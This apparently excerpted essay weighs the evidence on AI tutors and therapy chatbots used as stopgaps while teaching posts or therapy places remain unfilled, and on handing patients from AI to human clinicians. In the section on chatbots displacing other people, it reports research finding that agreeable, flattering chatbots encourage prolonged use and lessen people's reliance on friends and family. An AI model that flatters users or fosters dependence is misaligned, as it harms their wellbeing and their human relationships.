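Planning the AI's exit and keeping it available both assume that someone should have deployed it. The best argument against deploying it is that even an AI that works well can reduce the pressure to hire a person. An empty teaching post causes problems for the people in charge as well as for the pupils. Parents complain, colleagues refuse to cover another lesson, and newspapers print the number of vacancies. This pressure is part of why the people in charge hire, and an AI tutor that makes the gap tolerable removes some of it. The tutor also costs much less than a teacher, so whoever sets next year's budget has a reason to leave the post empty.

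On this view, an AI could help everyone who uses it and still harm people who would otherwise have had a teacher or therapist sooner.

A rough calculation shows how long a hiring delay would cancel out the benefit of an AI tutor. Suppose that without the tutor, the teaching post would stay empty for T months and the class would learn nothing. With the tutor, the class learns a fraction v of what it would learn with a teacher. If having the tutor leads the school to hire d months later, the class gains vT during the original gap and loses d(1 − v) during the delay. The class learns more with the tutor only if d is less than vT/(1 − v). For a three-month gap, that limit is a month and a half if the tutor is a third as good as a teacher, and about ten days if it is a tenth as good.

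These fractions are invented, but they show that a weak stopgap can do net harm even if it delays a hire only slightly. The objection fails if no teacher was ever going to come, because there would be no hire to delay.

### Vacancies in Jefferson Parish

Jefferson Parish, the largest school district in Louisiana, looks like a good place to test this. The Latin Times (2025) reported that the district had turned to AI for help while it tried to fill 140 vacancies, which left 3,000 students without a teacher on a given day. The software, Amira, listens to children read aloud and coaches them in English or Spanish when they get stuck.

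The district's vacancies then fell to 70 on the first day of school in August 2025, from 150 a year earlier, according to WRNO's *Jefferson Parish Teacher Shortage Reduced As School Year Starts* (2025). Officials credited recruitment and an in-house programme that certifies teachers. The shortage had already eased from five or six teachers per school in 2023 to fewer than two in 2024, according to WRNO's *Jefferson Parish Public Schools Need To Fill 140 Teacher Vacancies* (2024). Between those two years, the district had raised teachers' pay by $2,500 and closed several schools, and closing a school can remove vacancies without anyone being hired.

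At least one school in the district was using Amira by the 2023–24 school year, so vacancies fell while the AI was spreading. The substitution argument predicts the opposite, though vacancies might have fallen faster without Amira. The district is also a poor test of the argument, because Amira wasn't really doing the missing teachers' jobs. In WWNO's *Meet Amira, the AI tutor helping Louisiana students improve their reading skills* (2024), the school's principal says the school lacked tutors and describes the software as a supplement to classroom teaching.

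Jefferson Parish Schools' *Adjunct Retired Teacher* advertises part-time work, without benefits, for retired teachers to cover vacant posts until the district hires someone permanent. If stopgaps weaken the pressure to hire, this one seems more likely to do so than reading software, yet nobody would consider that a reason to leave a class without a teacher.

Human tutors are more exposed to competition from Amira than class teachers are. Yet Washington Examiner's *Louisiana schools to spend nearly $6M on AI tools, tutoring* reports that in a later round of federal grants, Jefferson Parish was due $779,400 for tutoring and $108,583 for AI. Most of this money was still going to tutoring, though one round of grants can't establish a trend.

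### Strikes over a remote teacher

Teachers in Britain have gone on strike over a related issue. TechRepublic's *UK Educators Push Back Against AI Use in the Classroom* (2025) describes The Valley Leadership Academy in Lancashire, which couldn't find enough qualified maths teachers. Since September 2025, a teacher 300 miles away has taught its top maths sets in Years 9 to 11 by video link, with another member of staff in the room. The school calls this a small, targeted response to the shortage. The National Education Union says it will "never tolerate the imposition of a virtual teacher".

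This virtual teacher is human, so the dispute is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that people can disagree about whether a post has been filled. The school has a qualified mathematician teaching the lessons. The strikers think the job still needs somebody in the building who can get to know the pupils, and they fear that other schools will copy the arrangement. An AI tutor would sharpen this disagreement, because once a school records an AI-led lesson as taught, it has less reason to keep advertising the post.

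The Great Schools Trust, which runs schools in Liverpool, Warrington and Bolton, plans to let teachers create deepfake "twins" of themselves that give each pupil video feedback. Teachers could choose whether to take part, humans would still teach every live lesson, and the trust's chief executive says it does not intend to replace them. That promise is fairly easy to keep while the teachers are there, but it would be harder to keep if one of them resigned and the school still had the twin.

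### Tutors that pupils don't use

Many pupils may also never use the AI tutor their school buys for them. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a 2026 brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, which studies tutoring, reports that 40% to 47% of students left to work alone never used the AI platform.

The figure comes from two randomised trials with 355 primary school pupils, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned some pupils to use an AI reading tutor alone and others to use it in small groups with a human helper. Every pupil was supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. The helpers encouraged the pupils and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. They were after-school programme staff in one district and older pupils in the other.

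Pupils working alone used the tutor for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, counting those who never logged on. The provider recommends 30 minutes a week. Helpers raised these averages by about one minute and four minutes respectively but didn't increase the share of pupils who ever logged on, and reading scores did not improve. Among pupils working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers already and were less likely to receive special education.

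This weakens the case for putting an AI tutor in a class without a teacher. For a pupil who never logs on, v is zero, so any delay in hiring is a pure loss. In another study the brief cites, 41% of 181,000 students with access to a maths platform never logged on, and differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use. If use depends so much on the adults in a school, it will probably be lowest among pupils without a teacher, who need one most.

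Neither trial had a group without the AI, though, and neither district was using it to cover a vacancy, so the results don't show whether an AI tutor is better than no teaching. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, is more hopeful about software. He told Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, that the evidence from structured programs that adapt to the pupil is promising when schools can organise their use well. A school with unfilled posts may struggle to do that.

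According to Langreo's summary of the brief, the strongest results so far come from AI tools built for human tutors. In one study, students whose tutors received AI suggestions during online sessions were four percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic, and nine points more likely if the tutor had a low rating. A short-staffed school might therefore do better to give the AI to an inexperienced substitute than to the pupils. The study didn't test this with substitutes, but the larger gain for low-rated tutors makes it a reasonable guess. This approach also keeps an adult in the room and makes it clear that the permanent post is still unfilled.

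### When the chatbot takes over from other people

Critics of using AI in mental health worry that people will use it too much. Vecchione and colleagues make this argument most fully. They argue that people turn to a chatbot because therapy costs too much or because they don't want to burden their friends. Many first use it for work or study and drift into personal matters without noticing. The chatbot is always available, tends to agree with them and encourages them to keep chatting. Over time it can become the main place where they deal with their feelings. Friends and relatives, who get tired and sometimes disagree, may then seem like harder work, and the chatbot gradually displaces both them and therapy.

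The researchers recruited 18 participants through flyers, TikTok and community networks, and followed them for up to six months. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept diaries for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview. A sample this small, drawn from existing users, can't show how common any of this is, and it probably over-represents people who think carefully about their use of AI.

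The interviews support the first part of the argument well. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. Diaries recorded sessions of up to four hours. Another participant said that a chatbot's questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem.

Vecchione and colleagues have much weaker evidence for displacement. They write that for most participants the chatbot "did not replace existing sources of support" but filled the gaps those sources left, and they rely mainly on other research. Some of it links AI companionship to smaller social networks, but people with few friends may be more likely to want an AI companion. They also cite a long-running experiment in which flattering AI made people less satisfied with real social interactions and less inclined to ask close friends and family for advice. This is much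 better evidence that displacement can happen, but it is about flattery, and a health service could choose a chatbot that flatters less.

Vecchione and colleagues want limits on long, repetitive conversations, routes to human help when someone in serious distress is using the system heavily, and penalties for companies that market a product as a "therapy bot". They doubt that warnings would change much, because participants already knew the risks and kept using chatbots for lack of anything better. They don't conclude that chatbots should never be used to fill the gap.

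### Laws that forbid the role

Illinois has gone further with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and restricts what they can hand over to AI. A therapist may not let an AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. A therapist must also review and approve any AI-drafted treatment plan. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

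The act still allows AI to schedule appointments, send reminders, process bills, help keep records and organise referrals. If AI records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

Most of the waiting-list chatbot that Kabrel and colleagues propose would probably be illegal in Illinois if a clinic offered it as part of therapy. The appointment reminders could stay, but motivational interviewing looks like the kind of conversation the act forbids. Symptom tracking is less clear, because adding up a patient's questionnaire answers may not count as detecting a mental state.

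Nevada also passed a law in 2025 that barred companies from offering AI that does the work of a mental health professional, and public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. A Nevada public school that can't find a counsellor therefore can't use a chatbot instead. This is the closest legislators have come to acting on the substitution argument, although banning AI from a post doesn't provide the money to hire a person.

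### Whether an empty gap gets filled

Nobody seems to have measured whether interim AI reduces hiring or funding, though schools have a motive to use it that way. Chris Agnew, a co-author of the Stanford brief, told Langreo that schools facing uncertain budgets might consider AI tutoring to cut costs. A test would compare how long posts stay open, and how much money goes to filling them, in similar places with and without the AI. Louisiana could be a good place to run it, since its pilot had reached 35 school systems by 2025, according to the Latin Times. An independent study of the pilot was under way by then, but a study that looked only at reading scores would miss any effect on hiring.

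Leaving a gap empty may also do little to close it. Patients were waiting months for therapy long before ChatGPT existed, and the pressure from those waits didn't produce enough therapists. The substitution argument is strongest where money and candidates exist and officials only need to be pressed to act. If there are no candidates, keeping up the pressure harms only the people waiting.

Kabrel and colleagues' point that general chatbots are spreading anyway is also a reply to the critics. It is largely right in mental health, and Vecchione and colleagues' participants are an example. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found a similar pattern in Reddit discussions, where people used general-purpose chatbots alongside friends, therapists and religious communities, and sometimes instead of them. Reddit users aren't typical, but they show that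 a service's decision not to offer AI doesn't necessarily stop people from using it to fill the gap. The Illinois act is limited in a similar way, because it is much easier to apply to a clinic's chatbot than to a general assistant that never claims to offer therapy.

The reply is much weaker in schools. A six-year-old without a reading tutor is unlikely to find one, and many of the children in Robinson and colleagues' trials didn't use their tutors even when they had time set aside for it.

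The reply also doesn't address substitution. A health service can't count patients as treated when they use ChatGPT on their own, so the waiting list stays as long as before. But if the service supplies the chatbot, it can start to report those patients as receiving care. A service that wants to use interim AI without weakening the case for hiring should therefore keep counting the person as waiting, or the post as vacant, until a human takes over.

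## Whether waiting-list chatbots help people reach and use therapy

A chatbot for people on a waiting list might ease their symptoms while they wait. It might also make them more likely to attend therapy and benefit from it. Either effect can occur without the other. A patient may feel better and skip the first appointment, or may arrive knowing what to ask for even though their symptoms haven't improved. The case for a planned handoff depends mainly on whether patients attend therapy and benefit from it, but researchers have mostly measured symptoms.

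### Symptoms in the London trial

The London trial of Wysa tests the effect on symptoms most directly, because it randomly assigned patients who had been referred to NHS Talking Therapies. According to *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, the researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625, got consent from 99 and randomised 76, with two patients receiving Wysa for each one who went without. They then lost contact with 30 of the 76.

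Over 12 weeks, depression scores on a 0-to-27 questionnaire fell by 2.62 points among patients with Wysa and 2.59 points among those without it. The other outcomes, including anxiety and quality of life, were also similar in the two groups.

A difference of 0.03 points looks like proof that the chatbot did nothing, but the trial was much too small to prove that. The uncertainty in a comparison of two groups depends on how many people are in each. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If all 76 patients had stayed, the groups would have contained about 51 and 25 people:

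√(1/51 + 1/25) ≈ 0.24

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here that is 2.8 × 0.24, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is close to a large effect. With 46 patients left, and assuming both groups lost people at the same rate, the figure rises to about 0.9.

Depression scores in the trial had a standard deviation of around five points, so an effect of 0.7 standard deviations is about three and a half points, roughly the advantage that Therabot's users had over the waiting group in the 2025 trial. If Wysa had worked equally well, the London trial would have had about a 40% chance of failing to detect the benefit. The London result is compatible with Wysa lowering scores by three points or raising them by three.

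The researchers had planned a larger trial. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Real-world investigation of the use of a mental health chatbot app* (2023), gives a target of 480 patients, which would have lowered the smallest detectable effect to about 0.27. The registration also excludes people who scored above 15 for depression, had suicidal thoughts or had been through the service before without success, so the trial left out many of the patients for whom a long wait is most worrying.

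Both groups also had access to the service's ordinary treatment, and those who completed the follow-up averaged nearly six sessions, so for much of the trial Wysa was an addition to therapy. Those sessions may explain much of the improvement in both groups. The trial did not register therapy attendance as an outcome. The control group was due to receive Wysa after three months, which rules out a longer comparison.

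Patients found Wysa easy to use and liked having support available, but the limits of its conversation put some of them off. The researchers found no evidence that Wysa treats depression, though they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

### Earlier programmes and apps

Trials of older digital programmes had similar results. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety During Psychotherapy Waiting* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight studies of people waiting for face-to-face therapy. Most of the programmes were online courses in cognitive behavioural therapy or problem solving, one came on a CD-ROM, and none was a chatbot. Five of the papers reported randomised trials, but two of these used the same data, so there were four separate trials.

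Only one of the four trials showed an advantage over its control group. It gave 136 German patients with depression either six online modules, with written feedback from a trained psychologist, or no programme. The advantage was moderate at the end (d = 0.55) and had barely shrunk five months later (d = 0.52). A Dutch trial with 269 patients also provided feedback from a coach, but its control group received a self-help book, and the two groups improved almost equally (d = 0.07). The Dutch programme may still have been useful, but the result suggests that before buying an expensive programme, a service should compare it with a cheap book.

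Huang and colleagues suspect that the way services presented the programmes made them less effective. Patients heard that the programme was an addition to therapy or a temporary measure, which may have lowered their expectations. In the Dutch trial, people who expected more were more likely to finish. An interim AI might have the same problem, since honestly describing it as a stopgap could discourage patients from using it. None of the trials tested this by describing the same programme in different ways.

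The University of Michigan ran a much larger trial with people who had an upcoming psychiatric appointment or had recently had their first. Horwitz, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Three Digital Interventions for Adults Seeking Psychiatric Services*, randomly assigned 2,079 adults to one of five arms. Some received SilverCloud, an app that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy, and others Headspace, a mindfulness app. Half of each group also got personalised messages about their sleep, activity and mood, and the fifth arm got only the messages.

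Depression scores fell by about 2.5 points in six weeks, with no significant difference between the arms. Two notifications a day did about as well as a complete app, although people used the apps for a median of only 36 minutes in total. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that any of the three helped. Scores elsewhere fell by almost the same amount without an app, by 2.59 points among the London controls and 2.63 among those waiting for Therabot. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved somewhat anyway.

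### Four chatbots at one service

The most detailed evidence on attendance comes from Trent Psychological Therapies Service, an NHS provider in Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire. In 2021 it introduced four chatbots built with Virtual Health Labs, and invited clients to use them by text message. *Evaluation of the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) Chatbot with Trent* (Karanika-Murray, Mutale and colleagues, 2022) compared clients who used each chatbot with clients who didn't have one. One of the four was called the DNA chatbot, after the NHS abbreviation for "did not attend".

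| Chatbot | What it did | Missed appointments per client | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Offered a new booking to people who had missed their assessment | 1.16 (controls 1.14) | 0.39 appointments attended (controls 0.59) |
| Step Up | Suggested things to do while waiting for more intensive therapy | No figure | 4.37 appointments attended (controls 6.33) |
| Solution | Before the first appointment, coached people on a current problem and helped them choose one or two actions | 0.29 (controls 0.36) | 0.11 cancellations (controls 0.18) |
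| Prepared Client | Before the first appointment, asked what people wanted from therapy and what questions they had for the therapist | 0.49 (controls 0.36) | 0.21 cancellations (controls 0.18) |

People who used the Solution chatbot missed 19% fewer appointments than controls, or seven fewer per 100 clients. The report's summary calls the chatbot effective at reducing missed appointments, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that it reduced cancellations is stronger, because that difference was significant. People who used Prepared Client missed 36% more appointments than controls, or 13 more per 100 clients, which was a significant increase.

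Prepared Client is the closest of the four to the waiting-list chatbot that Kabrel and colleagues propose, and it let people forward the conversation to their therapist. Its users missed more appointments than Solution's users did, although they liked it better. About 68% of their comments were positive and 11% negative, compared with 50% and 28% for Solution. A service that chose between the two by satisfaction alone would therefore have picked Prepared Client, despite its worse attendance. Karanika-Murray and colleagues conclude that how people feel about a chatbot will not necessarily affect what they do.

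### Who used them, and how much

The service randomly offered clients the Solution chatbot, the Prepared Client chatbot or no chatbot. The results could have been much more informative if the evaluators had compared everyone in the three groups, whether or not they took up the offer. Instead, they compared the people who used each chatbot with a control group, partly because they couldn't get data in time on those who declined. People who chose to use a chatbot may differ from the control group in ways that affect attendance.

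This could push the results in either direction. Someone who answers a text from a therapy service may be more organised than average and more likely to attend. But a chatbot that promises to prepare people for therapy may attract those who are nervous about going, and some users of Prepared Client said they found it easier to write things down than to say them to a person.

The gap in attendance between the two chatbots may also partly reflect the ages of the people who chose to use them. Users of Prepared Client were on average three and a half years younger than users of Solution. In a separate comparison at the same service, people who missed their assessment had an average age of 30, against 36 for those who attended, and were more likely to live in a deprived area.

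The attendance records also don't separate people who finished a chatbot from those who left after a question or two. In a four-week sample, only 31% of those who started Solution finished it, compared with 44% for Prepared Client. About half of those who started Solution left when it asked them to name their problem. If a chatbot had an effect on the people who finished it, the averages for all users would understate that effect.

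Low uptake would shrink any benefit to the service as a whole. Only 17% of the people who received a text about the DNA chatbot used it, and 25% of those who received one about Step Up did. The later chatbots were more popular, with 721 users in about a month. But if a quarter of the people invited to use Solution did so, and it actually prevented seven missed appointments per 100 users, the service would prevent fewer than two missed appointments for every 100 people it invited.

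### The larger Trent study

A later, much larger study of the same service had a less favourable result. *An evaluation of the use of automated chatbots within one psychological therapy* (Mutale, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined the two chatbots for people awaiting their first assessment. The chatbots were available to 4,329 patients, and a control group of 4,333 did not use one. The control group missed and cancelled significantly fewer appointments. Patients in the chatbot groups spent more days in therapy, and anxiety and depression improved in all groups.

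Mutale and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots can help keep patients engaged while they wait, and might reduce the frustration that leads some to drop out before therapy starts. The positive feedback and longer time in therapy partly support this, but the attendance results count against it. The service's clinical director co-wrote the paper, as did Tim Anstiss, who worked on the earlier evaluation for Virtual Health Labs. These ties are a reason to give the data more weight than the conclusion. They don't make the findings wrong, and a company with a product to sell would be unlikely to invent such mixed results.

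With so many patients, a small difference can be statistically significant. The difference here is 0.06 standard deviations, by the same calculation that gave 0.7 for the London trial. Judging by how much attendance varied in the 2022 data, that is about four missed appointments per 100 patients. The result is therefore good evidence that the groups differed, but the difference could be too small to matter much to a clinic.

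The longer time in therapy may explain some of the missed appointments. The 2022 report counted them per client, not per booking, so people who stay longer have more chances to miss one. A client who misses one booking in 20 would miss an average of 0.4 appointments over eight bookings and 0.6 over 12. But the causation could also run the other way, because missed and cancelled sessions make a course of therapy take longer. A rate per booked appointment would help to separate these possibilities.

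The comparison also mixes the effect of being offered a chatbot with the effect of using one, because one group consists of people who could use a chatbot and the other of people who didn't. The 2026 results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot improves attendance, but they don't prove that it reduces attendance.

### Missing an appointment after feeling better

Some people miss appointments because they no longer need them. In a UK study that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 123 patients used an online programme before starting face-to-face therapy, and around a fifth recovered before the therapy began. The study had no control group, so the programme may not have caused these recoveries. If people who recover skip their first session without telling anyone, a chatbot that helps people recover will appear to increase non-attendance.

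Early recovery probably isn't the main explanation for the Trent results. Step Up users attended about two fewer sessions than controls, and their anxiety and depression also improved less during therapy. If they had left early because they were well, we would expect their scores to have improved at least as much as the controls' scores. However, the service took both scores during therapy, so people whom the chatbot had already helped would have had less room to improve.

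Karanika-Murray and colleagues doubt that the chatbot caused the difference in sessions, because clients used it before therapy, not during it. They think another difference between the two groups may explain it. In the 2026 study, the chatbot groups stayed in therapy longer, which fits poorly with the idea that many of them recovered early and left.

None of this shows why particular people stayed away. The DNA chatbot did ask clients who declined a new booking for their reasons. A service would need this kind of information because a missed appointment could mean that someone has recovered, lost hope, found another therapist or forgotten the date.

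### Other evidence on attendance

The Michigan trial recorded clinic visits as well as symptoms. Among people who completed the follow-up, 77.5% had attended at least one appointment by then, and the proportion did not differ between the five arms. An app that teaches therapy skills therefore brought no more people to the clinic than short messages did. But about a third had already been to an appointment when they joined, and the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether all five arms increased attendance equally or not at all.

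Motivation is closer to what a preparatory chatbot is meant to change. In a Canadian trial included in the review by Huang and colleagues, 67 people waiting for cognitive behavioural therapy received either an online course in the therapy or a workbook. The course did not make them more motivated for the therapy than the workbook did. The trial was even smaller than the one in London, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

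Human help has produced a more encouraging result. Valentine, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Waiting-list interventions for children and young people*, reviewed 18 studies of 1,253 young people. Most of the studies involved some face-to-face contact. In one small randomised trial, fewer families dropped out if they had a brief consultation and advice appointment while they waited. Help during a wait can therefore keep people in a service, but these families met a professional, who may have reassured them that the service had not forgotten them. A chatbot might not have the same effect. The review also found that researchers had barely studied service outcomes such as attendance and cost.

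The present evidence does not justify buying a waiting-list chatbot to fill more appointments. A chatbot might do so for some patients, and the results for the Solution chatbot are a reason to test coaching on a specific problem again. The London trial can't rule out a moderate benefit for symptoms, but results from the older programmes suggest that a self-help book might work about as well. It is still defensible to offer a chatbot to people who want one, as long as they keep their place in the queue and the service monitors attendance.

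### From scripts to current models

Most of these results come from chatbots that could only give replies people had written in advance. *Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention*, a study of Wysa in Singapore, reports that the app's AI classifies what a user has typed, then follows a decision tree to a reply that clinicians have written and checked. According to the London trial's registry entry, Veeva likewise uses language processing to interpret messages but not to generate answers. The Trent chatbots also worked through set questions.

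A current language model would probably avoid some of the problems users reported. People told Trent that the replies felt generic, and many left Solution when it asked them to name a problem before they were ready. A model that can follow an ordinary conversation could let people start wherever they liked before it asked about the appointment. I expect more people would finish such a conversation, so the Trent completion rates probably understate what is possible now.

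Uptake may change less, because most people who ignored Trent's text messages never saw the chatbot, so better replies would not have persuaded them. Far more people are used to talking to AI now than in 2021. They might be more willing to accept the offer of a chatbot, or they might ignore it because they already use ChatGPT. Staff at Trent thought a personal introduction would work better than a text, and that advice applies whichever model the chatbot uses.

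Trials of generative chatbots don't yet suggest a much larger effect on symptoms. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found a small reduction in depression (g = −0.21) and no significant reduction in anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and the result for depression was no longer significant under a stricter statistical method. Generative chatbots did engage people more than rule-based ones. The trials used older models than the best now available, so their average result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

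These studies also mostly recruited the wrong people for judging waiting-list chatbots. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) recruited Therabot's participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms, not from a clinic's waiting list. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* tested a generative chatbot that used solution-focused therapy, the same approach as Trent's more promising chatbot. Both this chatbot and a version of ChatGPT without the special training reduced depression compared with no chatbot, but the participants were not seeking treatment.

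*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* better isolated the effect of generative AI. It randomly assigned 160 people to a version of Woebot with generative elements or the rule-based version, without telling them which they had. But the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up, so it couldn't test whether anyone went on to use therapy.

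Two studies come closer to ordinary services. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) was an observational study of a generative tool in NHS group therapy, and its users had already reached treatment. Sharp and colleagues' trial recruited people on waiting lists, but its chatbot was rule-based. No published randomised trial appears to have given a generative chatbot to patients on a service's waiting list and compared how many attended therapy. ISRCTN's *The benefits of using digital technology (the Wysa app and AI chatbot)* (2023) lists a completed evaluation, sponsored by Wysa's maker, that covers waiting periods as well as assessment and treatment.

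Better conversation could increase attendance or reduce it. A model that understands why someone dreads the first session can respond to that fear, unlike a script with a few fixed questions. But a patient who has talked to such a model every night for three months may lose interest in traditional therapy, as some of Kai's users seem to have done. Current models could therefore do better or worse than the Trent results suggest.

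## How a person is handed from an AI to a human

A chatbot can prepare someone well for human help, but that person may still never reach it. Suppose a 71-year-old man goes home from hospital on a Friday with new blood pressure tablets. An automated caller rings him on Sunday, and he says he feels dizzy when he stands up. The system has to recognise that a nurse should take over, tell him so, get his permission to pass on what he said, and summarise it accurately. A particular nurse then has to accept the case, and someone has to put the two of them in touch. If each of these six steps worked 95% of the time, independently, only about 74% of handoffs would succeed (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). A seventh step, checking afterwards that the two spoke, has to catch the failures.

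### Deciding that it is time

An AI can hand people to a human too often. Dora, an automated caller made by the British company Ufonia, phones people after cataract surgery and asks about symptoms such as pain and reduced vision. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary care at a Dutch eye clinic. A week after surgery, Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients for review. Clinicians who phoned the same patients found only one who needed a change in care. Dora had flagged that patient too, but a single case can't show that it rarely misses people. Its designers deliberately made it cautious, so a clinic that phoned everyone it flagged would still have to call more than half of its patients.

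At four weeks, Dora missed four of 98 patients whose care had to change. Three had symptomless complications that doctors found only by examining the eye, so better questions would not have helped. The fourth had a problem with the other eye.

An AI can also miss signs that a person would hear. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could detect frustration in 30 real follow-up calls, mostly chosen because they seemed likely to contain it. Detecting frustration matters because frustrated patients may hang up before they mention a symptom. Most replies in such calls are only one or two words long, and the same words can mean different things. For example, listeners judged "Some of the time" to be frustrated in one call and not in another.

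Given only transcripts, five models each caught three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word replies. Given audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 when instructed to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four with the instructions used for transcripts. A newer Gemini model did worse overall with audio than with transcripts, so giving the AI the patient's voice doesn't reliably solve the problem.

Since the AI will misjudge some cases, patients need to be able to ask for a human at any point. The American hospital group UHS lets them do this during its AI discharge calls, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

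The number of people an AI passes on doesn't show whether those who needed a human reached one, though services may still be tempted to judge the AI by it. For example, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot saved the nurses a lot of work by cutting the share of calls going directly to them by nearly two-thirds, but that figure doesn't cover whether the patients who needed a nurse got one.

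### Telling the person and asking what to share

If the caller tells the dizzy man only that "a nurse will be in touch", he doesn't know whether to wait by the phone, take tomorrow's tablet or go to hospital. He needs to know who will ring, by when, and what to do if he gets worse before then. This step fails when the message is vague or promises something the service can't deliver, or when the patient can't understand it. At Boston Medical Center, the standard automated call is in English, and a nurse should ring back within a few days. *Adapted Hospital Discharge Intervention*, a 60-person pilot there, adds a call from a nurse or another health professional for patients who prefer Spanish, Haitian Creole, Portuguese, Cape Verdean or Vietnamese.

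Consent can fail when it is all or nothing. A person who agrees on the first day to "share data with your care team" may not expect a therapist to read what they later write about their marriage. Limbic Access, a chatbot that people in England use to refer themselves for talking therapy, handles this better. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) explains that once the chatbot has the minimum it needs for a referral, it asks whether the person wants to add details about their symptoms. Those who decline still get their referral, but about 97% continue, so the service loses very little information by making this step optional.

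A service may have to share some things without the person's permission, such as an immediate threat to someone's life. The AI should explain this before the person confides in it, so that they can choose what to disclose.

### What the summary should hold

Therapists should get a summary rather than the raw logs. Kabrel and colleagues point out that reading the logs would add needlessly to therapists' work. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages, so a log that includes the replies could easily run to 500 entries. A therapist who skims it might miss the one line about suicide and still bear responsibility for having received it. Logs also contain a lot that is irrelevant to treatment, including private details about other people.

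A useful summary is short enough to read just before a first session or phone call. The examples here are invented:

| What it holds | Before therapy | After hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns in the person's own words | "I lie there going over what I said at work" | "The room goes round when I get up" |
| Course of symptoms | Depression score 14 in March and 11 in May, but sleep no better | Dizzy since Saturday, worse in the mornings |
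| What the person has tried | Kept a worry diary for two weeks, then stopped because it made evenings worse | Sits down until it passes, and has taken every tablet |
| Risks | Thoughts of suicide in April, no plan; said no when asked on 2 May | Nearly fell once, lives alone |
| Hopes for what comes next | Practical help, and not too much about childhood | To know whether to take tomorrow's tablet |

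The handoff note should keep the person's own words because a label can leave out useful details. "Reports anxiety" could describe many people on a waiting list. If a patient says they get dizzy when they stand up and the note records only "dizziness", the nurse could miss a sign that the patient's new tablets may be the cause. Each entry should also have a date and show whether the person said it or the AI inferred it.

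### Whether sending information ahead helps

The largest test of this idea is a study of Limbic Access, which attaches people's answers about symptoms and daily functioning to their record before a clinician assesses them. Rollwage and colleagues compared 21,568 patients who used it with 43,294 who came to the same services by other routes, such as a phone call or a GP's referral.

| | Limbic Access | Other routes |
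|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to another level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

The difference in recovery is too large to attribute to a better referral form. Patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot had somewhat milder problems. The researchers adjusted for severity using the level of treatment each patient received, but they had no data on the age or background of patients who came by other routes. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that sells the tool.

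A comparison among the chatbot's users is more informative. Of those who added clinical details, 58.7% recovered, compared with 46.9% of those who didn't. The details can therefore explain at most about 12 points of the 31-percentage-point difference between the chatbot and the other routes. This estimate is uncertain because only 153 patients without details finished treatment. Rollwage and colleagues reply that services with the tool also improved more than similar services without it, which suggests that self-selection isn't the whole explanation.

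The saving of nearly 13 minutes per assessment is easier to believe, though it came partly from the service booking shorter slots for simpler cases. Adding details made no significant difference to dropout, so a good summary may help the clinician without making the patient more likely to stay.

### Errors, and things people told only the AI

Rehman and colleagues report that up to 18% of the discharge materials written by earlier language models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies, and that newer models have reduced the risk. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an evaluation in which AI made discharge documents easier to read, but clinicians found factual errors and omissions in them. A fluent summary can therefore contain errors that its reader has no reason to suspect. Omissions are especially hard to notice. For example, "no suicidal thoughts" could mean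 that the person denied having them or that nobody asked.

Some errors occur before the AI writes the summary. In the Dutch evaluation, two patients told Dora that they had floaters, specks that drift across the vision. Dora failed to register this and asked again, and both then said no. A summary of those calls would have recorded the final answer correctly and still misled the doctor. The simplest safeguard is to read the summary back to the patient and ask what is wrong or missing. The clinician should then ask again about anything dangerous.

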